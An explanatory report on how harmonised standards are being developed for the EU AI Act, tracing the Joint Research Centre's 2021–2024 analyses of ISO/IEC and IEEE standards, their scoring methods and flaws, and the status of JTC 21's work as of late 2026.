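# The Joint Research Centre's analyses of AI standards for the EU AI Act

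## Harmonised standards under the AI Act and the role of the Joint Research Centre

The Joint Research Centre (JRC) is the European Commission's in-house science service. Since 2021 its researchers have compared technical standards for artificial intelligence with the requirements of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. They published four documents between 2021 and 2024, becoming more critical of the international standards over time. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, had the highest total score in 2021. In 2024 JRC researchers described it as not aligned with the Act in objectives and approach. The comparison matters in practice because the Act leaves most technical detail to standards, and EU law gives some of them legal effect.

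### What the Act leaves to standards

Most of the Act's detailed requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, which must meet them before being sold or used in the EU. A system can be high-risk if it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure, or if it is a safety component of a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as the one on medical devices. Articles 9 to 15 cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 requires the provider, the organisation that develops a system and places it on the market, to run a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the system.

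These articles set aims but leave the methods open. Article 15, for example, calls for an "appropriate level" of accuracy without naming a metric or threshold. Since the 1980s, EU product law has filled such gaps with harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. Because one number cannot suit every AI system, a standard on accuracy should, according to the Joint Research Centre's 2024 brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, set general requirements for how a provider chooses metrics and thresholds, shows that they suit the system, and documents the evidence.

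Only normative text, which sets requirements that an assessor can check, can give a provider a legal presumption of conformity. Informative text explains or advises, and the Joint Research Centre notes that a document containing only guidance cannot provide this presumption.

### From request to presumption of conformity

The Commission starts the procedure by issuing a standardisation request, a decision in which it asks European standards bodies to write standards for a law and specifies what they must cover. The EU recognises three such bodies: CEN, CENELEC for electrotechnical matters, and ETSI for telecommunications. CEN and CENELEC accepted the request for the AI Act, as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* records.

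JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Business Plan for JTC 21* (2022) names Danish Standards, Denmark's national standards body, as the committee's secretariat. Experts from industry, academia and civil society join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings as observers and counsellors. They can point out early where a text departs from the law, but do not draft it themselves, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*.

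National members normally vote twice on a draft European standard, first at an Enquiry, where they also comment, and then at a Formal Vote on the revised text. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC shortened this process for AI standards. Under the decision set out in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that succeeds at the Enquiry skips the Formal Vote, and JTC 21 deals with the comments in the next version. This saves time, but a first edition can be published with members' objections still unanswered. CEN and CENELEC called the measure exceptional and temporary, and argued that the process stays transparent because the Enquiry is open to all national members and stakeholders. On 27 November 2026 Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, whose office investigates maladministration in EU institutions, pressed the Commission for more transparency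 in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

A standard published by CEN and CENELEC has no legal effect until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. Before citing it, the Commission checks that the standard accurately reflects the Act. An annex to the standard maps the legal requirements to the clauses that address them.

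Once a harmonised standard is cited in the Official Journal of the European Union, authorities must presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. The European Commission describes this presumption of conformity as a shift in the burden of proof, because an authority that doubts a system must then show that it does not comply. If a standard covers only part of an article, the provider must still prove compliance with the rest.

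Use of a harmonised standard is voluntary, but a provider that complies by other means must demonstrate that those means are good enough. Certain product laws let a manufacturer do without an outside assessor if it applies harmonised standards. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI may use that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act. Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission may adopt when suitable standards are missing.

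### International standards as a source

JTC 21 does not have to write every standard itself, because its formal scope includes adopting suitable work from SC 42, the joint AI committee of the two main international standards organisations, ISO and IEC. The scope also commits JTC 21 to serve primarily EU legislation, policies, principles and values, however. SC 42 had published 44 standards by July 2026 and was developing another 48, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities. JTC 21 had published 18 documents and was working on 35.

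Under the Vienna agreement between CEN and ISO and the Frankfurt agreement between CENELEC and IEC, a European standard can refer to an international one, or the European bodies can adopt an international standard in full as a European standard. Alternatively, JTC 21 can draft its own standard.

The European Commission says it prefers to use international standards wherever they fit the AI Act, and cites ISO/IEC 42001 as one that does not. It considers that standard helpful for setting up an AI management system, but finds that its goals and definitions do not align with the quality management system in Article 17. The Commission says this is why it requested a new European standard.

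### The requests of 2023 and 2025

The Commission began talks with the standards bodies when it proposed the Act in April 2021. It adopted its first standardisation request, decision C(2023)3215, in May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force. CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline. In June 2025 the Commission updated the request with decision C(2025)3871, based on the final text of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps updated, gives August 2025 as the extended deadline and records that the bodies missed it too. The two requests are numbered M/593 and M/613 in standards catalogues, and both appear in iTeh Standards' entry for a draft cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282* (2026).

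The requests cover ten areas. The table below shows each area with the articles it supports and the matching JTC 21 documents that Portail Qualité listed in July 2026. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard, and "EN" marks a published one.

| Area | Article of the Act | JTC 21 document, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 |
| Governance and quality of datasets | 10 | prEN 18284; prEN 18283 on bias |
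| Record keeping through logs | 12 | prEN 18229-1 |
| Transparency and information for users | 13 | prEN 18229-2 |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 |
| Accuracy | 15 | prEN 18281, for computer vision only |
| Robustness | 15 | none listed |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 |
| Quality management, including monitoring after sale | 17 | EN 18286 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 |

The Luxembourg sheet includes only major items, so JTC 21 may be working on robustness even though that entry is empty. Article 11, on technical documentation, has no area of its own. Annex IV of the Act lists the minimum contents of that documentation, which leaves less for a standard to add.

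General-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products, also fall outside the ten areas. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for them and instead pointed their developers to a voluntary code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity. However, the Joint Research Centre stresses that the requested standards should apply to every high-risk system, including those that contain a general-purpose model.

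Part of the delay comes from how standards bodies work. They decide by consensus, and the Commission had explicitly asked for measures to include small companies and civil society alongside large industry. In its 2024 brief, the Joint Research Centre reports that before drafting began, participants often struggled to agree on which new standards the Act required and what each should cover.

### The position in December 2026

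One AI Act standard, EN 18286:2026 on quality management systems, has completed the whole procedure. The Commission requested it because ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit Article 17. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. The other requested standards were still in development when Parliament's research service updated its timeline on 21 October. JTC 21's total of 18 published documents can therefore overstate progress on the requested standards. Of the five that the Luxembourg sheet singles out, three are technical reports, which give information rather than set requirements, and a fourth sets competence requirements for professional AI ethicists.

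CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents the standard as a clearer way to show conformity with the Act, particularly with Article 17. The legal texts differ on whether the presumption of conformity extends to that article. In a recital to the 2025 request, the European Commission describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, which excludes Article 17. In the Digital Omnibus, legislators refer to a presumption for the requirements and obligations in Sections 2 and 3 of Chapter III of the Act, which include Article 17. Under either reading, EN 18286 gives a provider no presumption for risk management, data quality or any other requirement on the system itself. A provider therefore cannot rely on this standard alone to use the route without an outside assessor, which depends on standards or common specifications for all of Articles 8 to 15.

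The missing standards also helped delay the AI Act's high-risk rules. These were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for products under Annex I. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would have tied the start of the rules to the availability of standards and other support. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. The regulation, dated 8 July 2026, entered into force on 27 July, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes. The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, sixteen months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, twelve months later. The regulation's recitals give the late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as reasons for the delay.

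If a provider has lawfully placed at least one unit of a given type and model on the market before the relevant new date, it may keep selling further units without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. The Omnibus also allows all small and medium-sized companies to use simplified quality management, which was previously reserved for microenterprises. Quality management is the only duty for which a cited standard already exists.

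A new paragraph in Article 40 obliges the Commission to request, without undue delay, further standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and their sector's product law together. These are to build on the harmonised standards already cited under each law, so they depend on the drafts that are now late. Under separate rules for machinery, the Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery regulation by August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on those made for the AI Act.

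### The JRC and its four documents

The JRC began as a nuclear research centre under the Euratom Treaty of 1957 and now supplies scientific advice across EU policy. In the standards procedure, the Commission adopts the requests and decides on citation, and the experts in JTC 21 write the texts. JRC researchers can inform both but do not make these decisions. For each of the ten areas, their 2024 brief offers considerations that standards writers may take into account.

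In the 2021 report, *AI Watch: AI Standardisation Landscape*, Stefano Nativi and Sarah De Nigris scored existing and draft standards against the Commission's proposal for the Act by matching their texts. For the January 2023 report, Josep Soler Garrido, Songül Tolan and colleagues had experts score standards from the IEEE, an international engineers' association that publishes its own standards. The May 2023 report, *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan in support of the AI Act*, by Soler Garrido, Delia Fano Yela and colleagues, reviewed the international standards that JTC 21 was then planning to use. In the October 2024 brief, Soler Garrido, De Nigris, Elias Bassani and colleagues set out what harmonised standards would need to contain now that the Act was final.

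Each document carries a notice that its contents do not represent an official position of the Commission. The JRC's scores therefore did not determine whether a standard was adopted or cited in the Official Journal.

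## The 2021 report and its scoring of standards by matching text

In *AI Standardisation Landscape*, Nativi and De Nigris (2021) examined which standards could help a provider meet the requirements the Commission had proposed for high-risk systems, and which requirements no standard addressed. They concluded that many relevant standards existed or were in development, so work on the Act could build on them. That conclusion depends on a scoring method that detects whether a standard contains text on a topic, so a high score does not show that the text would require a provider to do anything.

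### From 140 documents to 22

Nativi and De Nigris first collected nearly 140 specifications from earlier surveys, the roadmaps and websites of standards bodies, and expert groups. Some, such as those on big data, were only loosely related to AI. They then narrowed the list to about 90 that dealt with AI and its risks, applied across sectors, and set out technical solutions rather than basic vocabulary. They also dropped standards that an organisation would need only because another standard refers to them.

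The researchers matched these 90 standards to the Act's requirements using abstracts and other catalogue data, with comments from standards experts. Where the experts disagreed, the researchers kept every assessment. This mapping could not show which part of a requirement a standard addressed, or how fully, so they then analysed the full text of 22 standards, 16 from ISO/IEC and 6 from ETSI's group on securing AI.

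The Joint Research Centre chose the 22 standards because they looked most promising and it could obtain their text, so the results are weak evidence about AI standards in general. It left standards from the IEEE and ITU-T, the standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union, for a later version, and excluded biometrics.

### Turning the law into a checklist

The 2021 report groups the proposal into eight requirements, treating accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as one. It restates each as a short list of sub-requirements, 24 in all. Human oversight, for example, has three: preventing or minimising risks to health and safety, measures for the provider or user to implement, and the overseer's ability to understand the system and override or stop it.

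Each requirement also had a list of keywords. The twelve for human oversight include specific phrases such as "human in the loop" and very common words such as "risk", "decision" and "correct". A program searched each standard for these keywords, alone and in combination, and took account of where they appeared. Experts then read the standard and judged whether each match was relevant in context.

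The expert check changed some results. In ISO/IEC 24372, an overview of computational approaches to AI, the search found many relevant paragraphs, but the reviewers decided that none would help put a requirement into practice, so the standard scored zero.

The sub-requirements vary greatly in size, but each counts equally within its requirement. One of the two sub-requirements for quality management contains thirteen items, from a compliance strategy to incident reporting. For data governance, one sub-requirement covers everything about training, validation and test data, and the other covers systems that are not trained on data. No standard addressed untrained systems, so none could score above 0.5 for data governance, however thoroughly it dealt with training data.

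### The operationalisation index

Nativi and De Nigris define operationalisation as turning abstract concepts into measurable observations. Their operationalisation index, a score from 0 to 1, tests for something simpler. A sub-requirement counts as 1 if the standard contains any matching text and as 0 if it contains none. The score for a requirement is the share of its sub-requirements with a match:

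**Requirement score = sub-requirements with matching text ÷ all sub-requirements of that requirement**

The total index is the average over the requirements that the standard addresses at all:

**Total = sum of the requirement scores ÷ number of requirements with a score above zero**

ISO/IEC 42001 received these scores:

| Requirement | Sub-requirements matched | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Data and data governance | 1 of 2 | 0.5 |
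| Technical documentation | 1 of 2 | 0.5 |
| Record-keeping | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| Transparency | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| Human oversight | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 2 of 2 | 1 |
| Risk management | 5 of 6 | 0.83 |
| Quality management | 2 of 2 | 1 |

The scores add up to 5.58. The calculation leaves out record-keeping because its score is zero, so the sum is divided by seven, giving an overall score of 0.79, the highest of the 22. Dividing by all eight requirements would give 0.70. ISO/IEC 42001 would still come first, but ISO/IEC 38507, on the governance of AI by organisations, would fall from second place at 0.76 to third at 0.48.

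ISO/IEC 42001 might not have ranked first if the results table had covered the whole checklist. The checklist has three sub-requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but the table omits the one on feedback loops in systems that keep learning after sale. Unless the text of ISO/IEC 42001 also addressed feedback loops, including this item would cut its score for that requirement to 0.67 and its total to 0.75, just behind ISO/IEC 38507.

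The report's average leaves out zeros so as not to penalise specialised standards. ETSI SAI 003, on security testing, matched one of the two sub-requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and no others, so its total was 0.5. ISO/IEC 24668, a framework for managing big data analytics, addressed seven requirements but scored low on most of them, for a total of 0.30. A standard can therefore lose points by addressing more requirements. If ETSI SAI 003 had also matched one of the six risk management sub-requirements, its total would have dropped from 0.5 to 0.33.

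The low total for ISO/IEC 24668 does not follow from the published formula, however. Its results sheet lists a match for every scored sub-requirement on record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. That should give a score of 1 for each of the four and a total of about 0.76, level with ISO/IEC 38507. The reviewers may have given partial credit where the matching text lacked detail. This would be sensible, but the formula does not allow for it, and they do not seem to have done it consistently. For quality management, the sheets for ISO/IEC 20547-3 and ISO/IEC 24029-1 list the same three matched items, yet the first scored 0.25 and the second 0.5.

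The printed total for ISO/IEC 4213, on measuring the performance of machine-learning classifiers, also appears to be wrong. The results table lists 0.58 and the standard's own sheet lists 0.6, but the standard's five scores above zero add up to 2.41, an average of 0.48. The other 21 totals in the table match their rows to within 0.01. The correction would move ISO/IEC 4213 from the report's medium band, which starts at 0.5, to the low band.

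### The suitability index

A standard can address the right topics and still be hard to use, for instance because it is an early draft. The suitability index therefore adds four traits to the total operationalisation index:

**S = (w₁O + w₂G + w₃C + w₄T + w₅M) ÷ m**

Here O is the total operationalisation index. G is generality, or how widely the standard applies across sectors and technologies. C records whether tools such as testing, inspection or certification exist to check compliance. T is the type of document, with harmonised standards ranked highest and technical reports lowest, and M is maturity, from first proposal to publication. The w values are weights between 0 and 1, and m is a normalisation factor whose value the report does not give.

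They calculated the index twice, once for people implementing the Act and once for AI developers, who need standards they can use now. O has a weight of 1 in both versions. The authors describe the other weights as four times larger for developers, but the printed values are sixteen times larger and exceed the formula's own limit of 1:

| Trait | Weight for implementers | Printed weight for developers | Weight if four times larger |
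|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | 0.175 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Compliance tools | 0.125 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Document type | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
| Maturity | 0.075 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

The values in the last column fit both the description and the limit, so the printed ones may be typing errors. If each trait runs from 0 to 1, the operationalisation index would supply at most one eleventh of a developer's score with the printed weights, and up to two sevenths with the smaller weights.

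The developer version was meant to favour mature standards, but maturity has the smallest weight in both versions, and the four traits keep the same proportions to one another. Generality does little to separate the standards because the authors rated all 22 as applying across sectors. Nearly the same standards ranked highest in both versions, and the authors took this as a sign that these standards suited both audiences. The comparison tests how much the four traits count together against the operationalisation index, but not the effect of giving maturity more weight than, say, document type.

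### The six core standards and the gaps

Nineteen of the 22 standards proved relevant to at least one requirement. The three exceptions were ISO/IEC 24372 and two ETSI documents, one defining threats to AI and the other describing the problem of securing it.

Nativi and De Nigris then formed two groups of nine standards each. Standards in the first group had a very high score on at least one requirement, and those in the second had good suitability from both viewpoints. They called the six standards that appeared in both groups the core standards.

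| Standard | Subject | Type and stage in 2021 | Requirements addressed | Printed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 4213 | Classification performance | Technical specification, committee draft | 5 | 0.58 |
| ISO/IEC 5338 | AI life cycle processes | International standard, in preparation | 5 | 0.53 |
| ISO/IEC 23894-2 | Risk management | Guidelines, committee draft | 8 | 0.66 |
| ISO/IEC 24027 | Bias | Technical report, committee draft | 4 | 0.54 |
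| ISO/IEC 38507 | Governance of AI | International standard, at enquiry | 5 | 0.76 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI management systems | International standard, in preparation | 7 | 0.79 |

None of the six standards had been published, and standards bodies could still change their content. The score for ISO/IEC 42001 applies to an early working draft.

The traits in the suitability index strongly affected the second group. ISO/IEC 24668 qualified with a total operationalisation index of only 0.30, while ISO/IEC 5469, a technical report on functional safety still at the proposal stage, scored 0.64 and did not qualify. The corrected total for ISO/IEC 4213 would lower its suitability too, but the 2021 report shows suitability only as positions in diagrams, so a reader cannot tell whether the standard would stay in the core.

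No standard scored above 0.5 for data governance, technical documentation or record-keeping. The authors split the data governance requirement in a way that capped scores at 0.5, and fourteen standards reached that cap. The shortage looks more real for record-keeping, which only two standards addressed. Three addressed technical documentation, but the authors doubted that it needed a standard because the Act already lists what the documentation should contain.

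Three sub-requirements had no match in any of the 22 texts:

- data governance for systems that are not trained on data
- keeping a single file of technical documentation
- considering whether children are likely to have access to the system

These findings of gaps are more reliable than the high scores. A standard can mention human oversight without setting a requirement for it, but it cannot contain a requirement on children's access if it has no text on the subject.

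### What a match leaves open

ISO/IEC 38507, for example, scored 1 for both transparency and human oversight. But Nativi and De Nigris describe it in an annex as a "high level, principles-based advisory standard" for the governing bodies of organisations, and following advice cannot give a provider a presumption of conformity. ISO/IEC 24027 also scored 1 for transparency, although it was a technical report, a type of document that Nativi and De Nigris describe as explanatory.

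The authors recognised part of this limit, that a full score did not mean a standard had enough detail to follow. Three standards received the full score of 1 for human oversight, but the authors found that these gave mostly broad guidance and that developers might need more specific standards for their sector or technology.

Matching text also fails to distinguish risks to an organization from risks to the people its systems affect. The report describes ISO/IEC 23894 as guidelines on managing risk "faced by organizations", while the Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company might see a biased hiring tool mainly as a threat to its reputation and accept the risk if a scandal seems unlikely, leaving the applicants unprotected. The keyword "risk" matches in either case, and ISO/IEC 23894-2 scored 0.83 for risk management.

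The abstract-based stage of the analysis placed ISO/IEC 42001 only under quality management, while the full-text stage found that it addressed seven of the eight requirements. Some increase is expected because an abstract leaves out detail. But a management standard can also mention most of the Act's topics while leaving each organisation to decide what to do about them. The high score is therefore compatible with the Joint Research Centre's later view that the standard's objectives and approach do not align with the Act.

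Outsiders cannot settle the question from the published results. For intellectual property reasons, the authors withheld the tables that link passages in the standards to sub-requirements. The public sheets show that ISO/IEC 42001 matched all three sub-requirements on human oversight, but not whether the matching passages set requirements or merely mention the subject.

Nativi and De Nigris warned that their scores could change as drafts developed, and that the most relevant standards might overlap because different groups had written them independently. They expected about 50 more AI standards by the end of 2023, some of which might fill the gaps, and advised the Commission to repeat the analysis regularly. They also planned to apply the same method to the IEEE standards. Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023) examined those standards in *Artificial Intelligence Standardisation Landscape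 Update*, and also considered how prescriptive each text was and whether it was aimed at products.

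## The 2023 expert reviews of IEEE standards and the European work plan

In *AI Watch*, Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023) replaced the keyword search of 2021 with reviews by experts, who read each standard and judged how much it would help a provider comply with the Act. The JRC released the report on 9 January 2023, while the European standards bodies were preparing for the Commission's first request. In May 2023 a second team with the same lead author compared JTC 21's planned standards with the Act. Both teams found useful material in international standards, but the standards only partly covered the Act's requirements.

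### How the reviewers worked

The January report covers eight IEEE documents whose full texts the JRC did not have in 2021. Five are standards: IEEE 7000 on ethical design, P7001 on transparency, P7003 on bias, 7010 on human well-being and P2841 on evaluating deep learning. The other three are sets of certification criteria, which list the evidence an assessor should look for. IEEE supplied the texts, most of them unfinished or not publicly available at the time.

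Two JRC experts read each document separately and filled in the same questionnaire. It covered general qualities, such as how detailed the document was, whether it applied across sectors, how easily a provider could demonstrate compliance, and whether it filled a gap left by ISO/IEC standards. They also noted which clauses addressed each paragraph of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and of Article 17 on quality management, but left out conformity assessment. The two then met and agreed on a single review.

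A different group of experts compared the three most relevant standards, IEEE 7000, P7001 and P7003, with ISO/IEC work on the same subjects. This second round produced no scores, so ISO/IEC 42001 has no coverage score to compare with its 2021 result.

### The coverage score

For each article that a document mainly addressed, the two readers agreed on a coverage score from 0 to 1. Soler Garrido and colleagues describe it as an approximate product:

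**Coverage score ≈ breadth of coverage × depth of coverage**

Breadth is how much of the article the document covers, and depth is how thoroughly it covers it. A score of 1 means the document covers the whole article with the best level of detail. Any score above 0 means at least some clauses would help a provider.

Multiplying breadth by depth lowers the scores. A standard that covers three quarters of an article at three quarters of the ideal depth gets 0.75 × 0.75, or 0.56. After rounding, 31 of the 36 published scores equal the product of two multiples of 0.25, so the reviewers may usually have rated breadth and depth on a five-point scale from 0 to 1. They published only the product, so a score of 0.38 could mean that a standard covers three quarters of an article at half the ideal depth, or half of the article at three quarters of that depth.

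These scores cannot be compared with the 2021 operationalisation index, which gave a full point for any matching text. A standard with one vague sentence on each part of human oversight could score 1 in 2021, but its coverage score would be close to 0. ISO/IEC 23894-2 scored 0.83 for risk management in 2021 and IEEE 7000 scored 0.56 in 2023, yet the JRC's experts considered IEEE 7000 more prescriptive.

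The coverage score also depends on the judgement of very few people. The January report gives only the score each pair of reviewers agreed on, so outsiders cannot tell how much the two first disagreed. Few outsiders could have repeated the exercise, because most of the texts were not public. The authors advise readers not to rely on the scores alone.

### What the IEEE documents covered

The table shows all 36 scores. A dash marks a requirement that the readers did not score, in some cases because the document only touched on it.

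| Document | Risk management | Data | Record-keeping | Transparency | Human oversight | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Quality management |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7000, ethical design | 0.56 | 0.25 | – | 0.33 | – | – | – |
| P7001, transparency | – | – | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.38 | – | – |
| P7003, bias | 0.56 | 0.60 | – | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.12 | – |
| IEEE 7010, well-being | 0.38 | – | – | – | – | – | 0.12 |
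| P2841, deep learning | 0.20 | – | – | – | – | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Accountability criteria | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Transparency criteria | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Bias criteria | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 | – | 0.38 |

Only five scores exceed 0.5. The highest, 0.75, went to P7001 for record-keeping, a requirement that only two standards had addressed in 2021. P7001 gives developers specific guidance on logging, such as using standard formats and recording timestamps, inputs, outputs and decisions. Although it is a transparency standard, it scored 0.22 for transparency. Article 13 lists items that the instructions for use must contain, while P7001 deals mostly with explaining how a system behaves.

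P7003 scored 0.60 for data because it described in detail how bias enters datasets, for example through proxies, data that stand in for a protected trait as a postcode might for ethnicity. It gave less guidance on choosing metrics and thresholds, or on deciding when a bias is justified. The Act has no separate article on bias, so a standard on bias can score modestly on several articles and still meet an important need. For this reason, Soler Garrido and colleagues recommended P7003 as a priority source. They also described all the standards they reviewed as mature, which does not fit their finding that parts of P7003 were still undeveloped.

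P2841 reached 0.50 for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but the experts did not select it for the second round. It lists many things to check in a deep learning model but few techniques for checking them. It also covers the evaluation of a single model, while a high-risk product usually contains other software. ISO/IEC already had more technical standards on robustness and classification performance. IEEE 7010 measures well-being largely through surveys and statistical indicators, which are better for measuring the effects of widespread AI use than the risks of one product.

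The certification criteria cover more requirements than the standards, usually in less depth. The reviewers found about half of the accountability criteria repetitive, abstract or not directly applicable to the Act. Many of the transparency criteria depend on words such as "appropriate" and "adequate", which leave much to the assessor's judgement. IEEE later released a certification programme based on the criteria, which the authors thought might solve some of these problems.

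The accountability criteria's score of 0.56 for human oversight looks too high. It is higher than P7001's, although the same review describes the criteria as lacking substantial depth on any requirement. The score is breadth multiplied by depth, and breadth cannot exceed 1, so a score of 0.56 implies a depth of at least 0.56. The reviewers may have applied the definition loosely.

### IEEE 7000 and the choice of values

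IEEE 7000 sets out a process for designing a product. The provider works out how people will use it, consults those with a stake in it, and identifies the values involved, such as fairness or privacy. The provider then ranks these values and translates them into ethical requirements, then into technical controls. It must keep the ethical requirements traceable. Soler Garrido and colleagues valued this process because it leads to features that engineers can build and test in a particular product.

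The standard also specifies what evidence to keep, so an assessor can easily check whether a provider followed the process. But it does not prescribe which values the provider should choose. A company that makes software to detect cheating in online exams might rank fair grading first and design most of its controls around catching cheats. It could document every step and still give little weight to students whom the software wrongly flags because of a disability. IEEE 7000 requires providers to prioritise legal requirements, which should reduce this risk. An assessor would still have to examine the chosen values separately, because the standard does not cover that assessment.

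The reviewers also found that IEEE 7000 mainly covers concept and development, while Article 9 requires risk management throughout a system's life, including after sale. The standard applies to products of all kinds, so it has little detail on typical AI risks, such as those from training data or hard-to-interpret models.

The JRC proposed extending IEEE 7000 to later stages and adding the interests that the Act protects (health, safety and fundamental rights), so that assessors would give them priority. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) argues that no technical standard can certify respect for fundamental rights, because violations depend too much on context and require a court's judgement, but that standards can still encourage good practice. This objection does not defeat the JRC's proposal, which concerned the risk management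 process in Article 9. An amended IEEE 7000 could make the exam company look for discrimination, even though following the standard would not prove that the software does not discriminate.

### Comparison with ISO/IEC standards

The second group of experts viewed ISO/IEC 23894 less favourably than its 2021 score would suggest. They found its general framework consistent with part of Article 9 and its examples of AI risks useful. However, most of the text is informative rather than normative, and it concerns risks faced by organisations. Soler Garrido and colleagues concluded that it did not seem intended for managing risk in developing a particular product.

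In January 2023, the reviewers described parts of the ISO/IEC 42001 draft as relevant to risk management and similar in maturity to IEEE 7000, but credited IEEE 7000 with a product design perspective that the ISO/IEC documents lacked. This already distinguished managing an organisation from designing a safe product, but JRC authors did not use that distinction to criticise ISO/IEC 42001 until more than a year later.

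On transparency, the IEEE and ISO/IEC drafts complemented each other. P7001 defines levels of transparency without explaining how to reach them, while ISO/IEC TS 6254 catalogues methods for explaining why a model produced a particular output. The lower levels in P7001 call for documentation, scenarios and training materials, which fit the Act well. The highest levels call for explanations that developers in early 2023 often could not produce reliably. The draft of TS 6254 acknowledged that researchers did not know whether the explanations from some methods reflected how the system had reached its decision.

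The authors therefore advised European standards writers to favour simpler, proven methods, such as clear user interfaces and well-calibrated confidence figures. They also warned against neglecting controls that let a person intervene in a system's operation. P7001 had little on such controls, which partly explains its score of 0.38 for human oversight.

### A stricter test and more gaps

In 2021, Nativi and De Nigris included technical reports and very early drafts among their promising standards. The January 2023 team used a stricter test, based on discussions in JTC 21's Strategic Advisory Group, which was planning the European standards. The test excluded documents without normative content, as well as early drafts that might not mature before the Act entered into force.

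The effect is clearest for bias. ISO/IEC 24027, one of the six core standards of 2021, is a technical report and so fails the test. ISO/IEC was developing a technical specification, ISO/IEC 12791, to build on it, but the draft was little more than an outline. This left IEEE's P7003, though unfinished, as the most developed candidate.

Soler Garrido and colleagues also looked for standards to fill gaps in transparency, human oversight and robustness. Three standards had received the full score for human oversight in 2021. The researchers attribute the additional gaps to the stricter criteria.

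The test applied to whole documents, so the scores could still include credit for informative passages. IEEE 7000 received 0.25 for data governance largely because of such passages. A coverage score can therefore overstate how much a standard would contribute to a presumption of conformity.

The test came from JTC 21's own discussions, so the JRC's list of gaps came partly from the committee it was advising. If JTC 21 later planned work on the same gaps, that alone would not show that the JRC had influenced it. The January report's recommendations on IEEE content are more distinctive. The report suggested using P7003 and P7001 in a planned European standard on trustworthiness, and complementing IEEE 7000 with planned European work on AI risks.

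IEEE standards were less straightforward to use than international standards from ISO or IEC, because the Vienna and Frankfurt agreements do not cover IEEE. ISO/IEC was already adopting IEEE 7000, which would make later European adoption easier. For the other two standards, the reviewers urged standards bodies to find ways to use the content and noted that these bodies could select passages without adopting a whole document.

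### The May 2023 report on JTC 21's plans

In *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan in support of the AI Act*, Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues (2023) evaluated how well the standards that JTC 21 was considering covered the Act. The JRC published this analysis on 17 May 2023, five days before the European Commission adopted its first standardisation request. The report's keywords include all ten areas of that request, among them conformity assessment, which the January reviewers had left out.

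The May team found that the international standards under consideration already covered part of the Act's requirements. JTC 21 planned European standards to address many of the remaining gaps. Soler Garrido and colleagues highlighted subjects that needed more attention and, where possible, pointed to other existing standards or proposed broadening the scope of the European ones.

The second finding is weaker evidence than the first, because it concerns standards that experts had not yet written. Some planned documents could not have given a presumption of conformity even when finished. For example, Portail Qualité's 2023 list of JTC 21 projects includes a technical report with a checklist for managing AI risks, and the January test excluded technical reports. Other projects did not correspond to the Commission's request. Gornet and Maxwell cite standards on AI-enhanced nudging and on the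 competence of AI ethicists as examples.

International standards also remained in JTC 21's programme after the May report. In February 2024, CEN-CENELEC listed ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 among the standards it was adopting.

### Commission policy staff as authors

The May report describes itself as an "independent expert-based analysis". Five of its eight authors worked at the JRC. The other three were Tatjana Evas, Antoine-Alexandre André and Salvatore Scalzo, whom the January report had thanked as colleagues from DG CNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy.

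That department was closely involved in the standards procedure. André, a member of its unit A.2, gave the presentation *Standardisation work in support of AI Act* in February 2024. The European Commission's 2025 draft of the revised standardisation request lists the same unit as the contact point.

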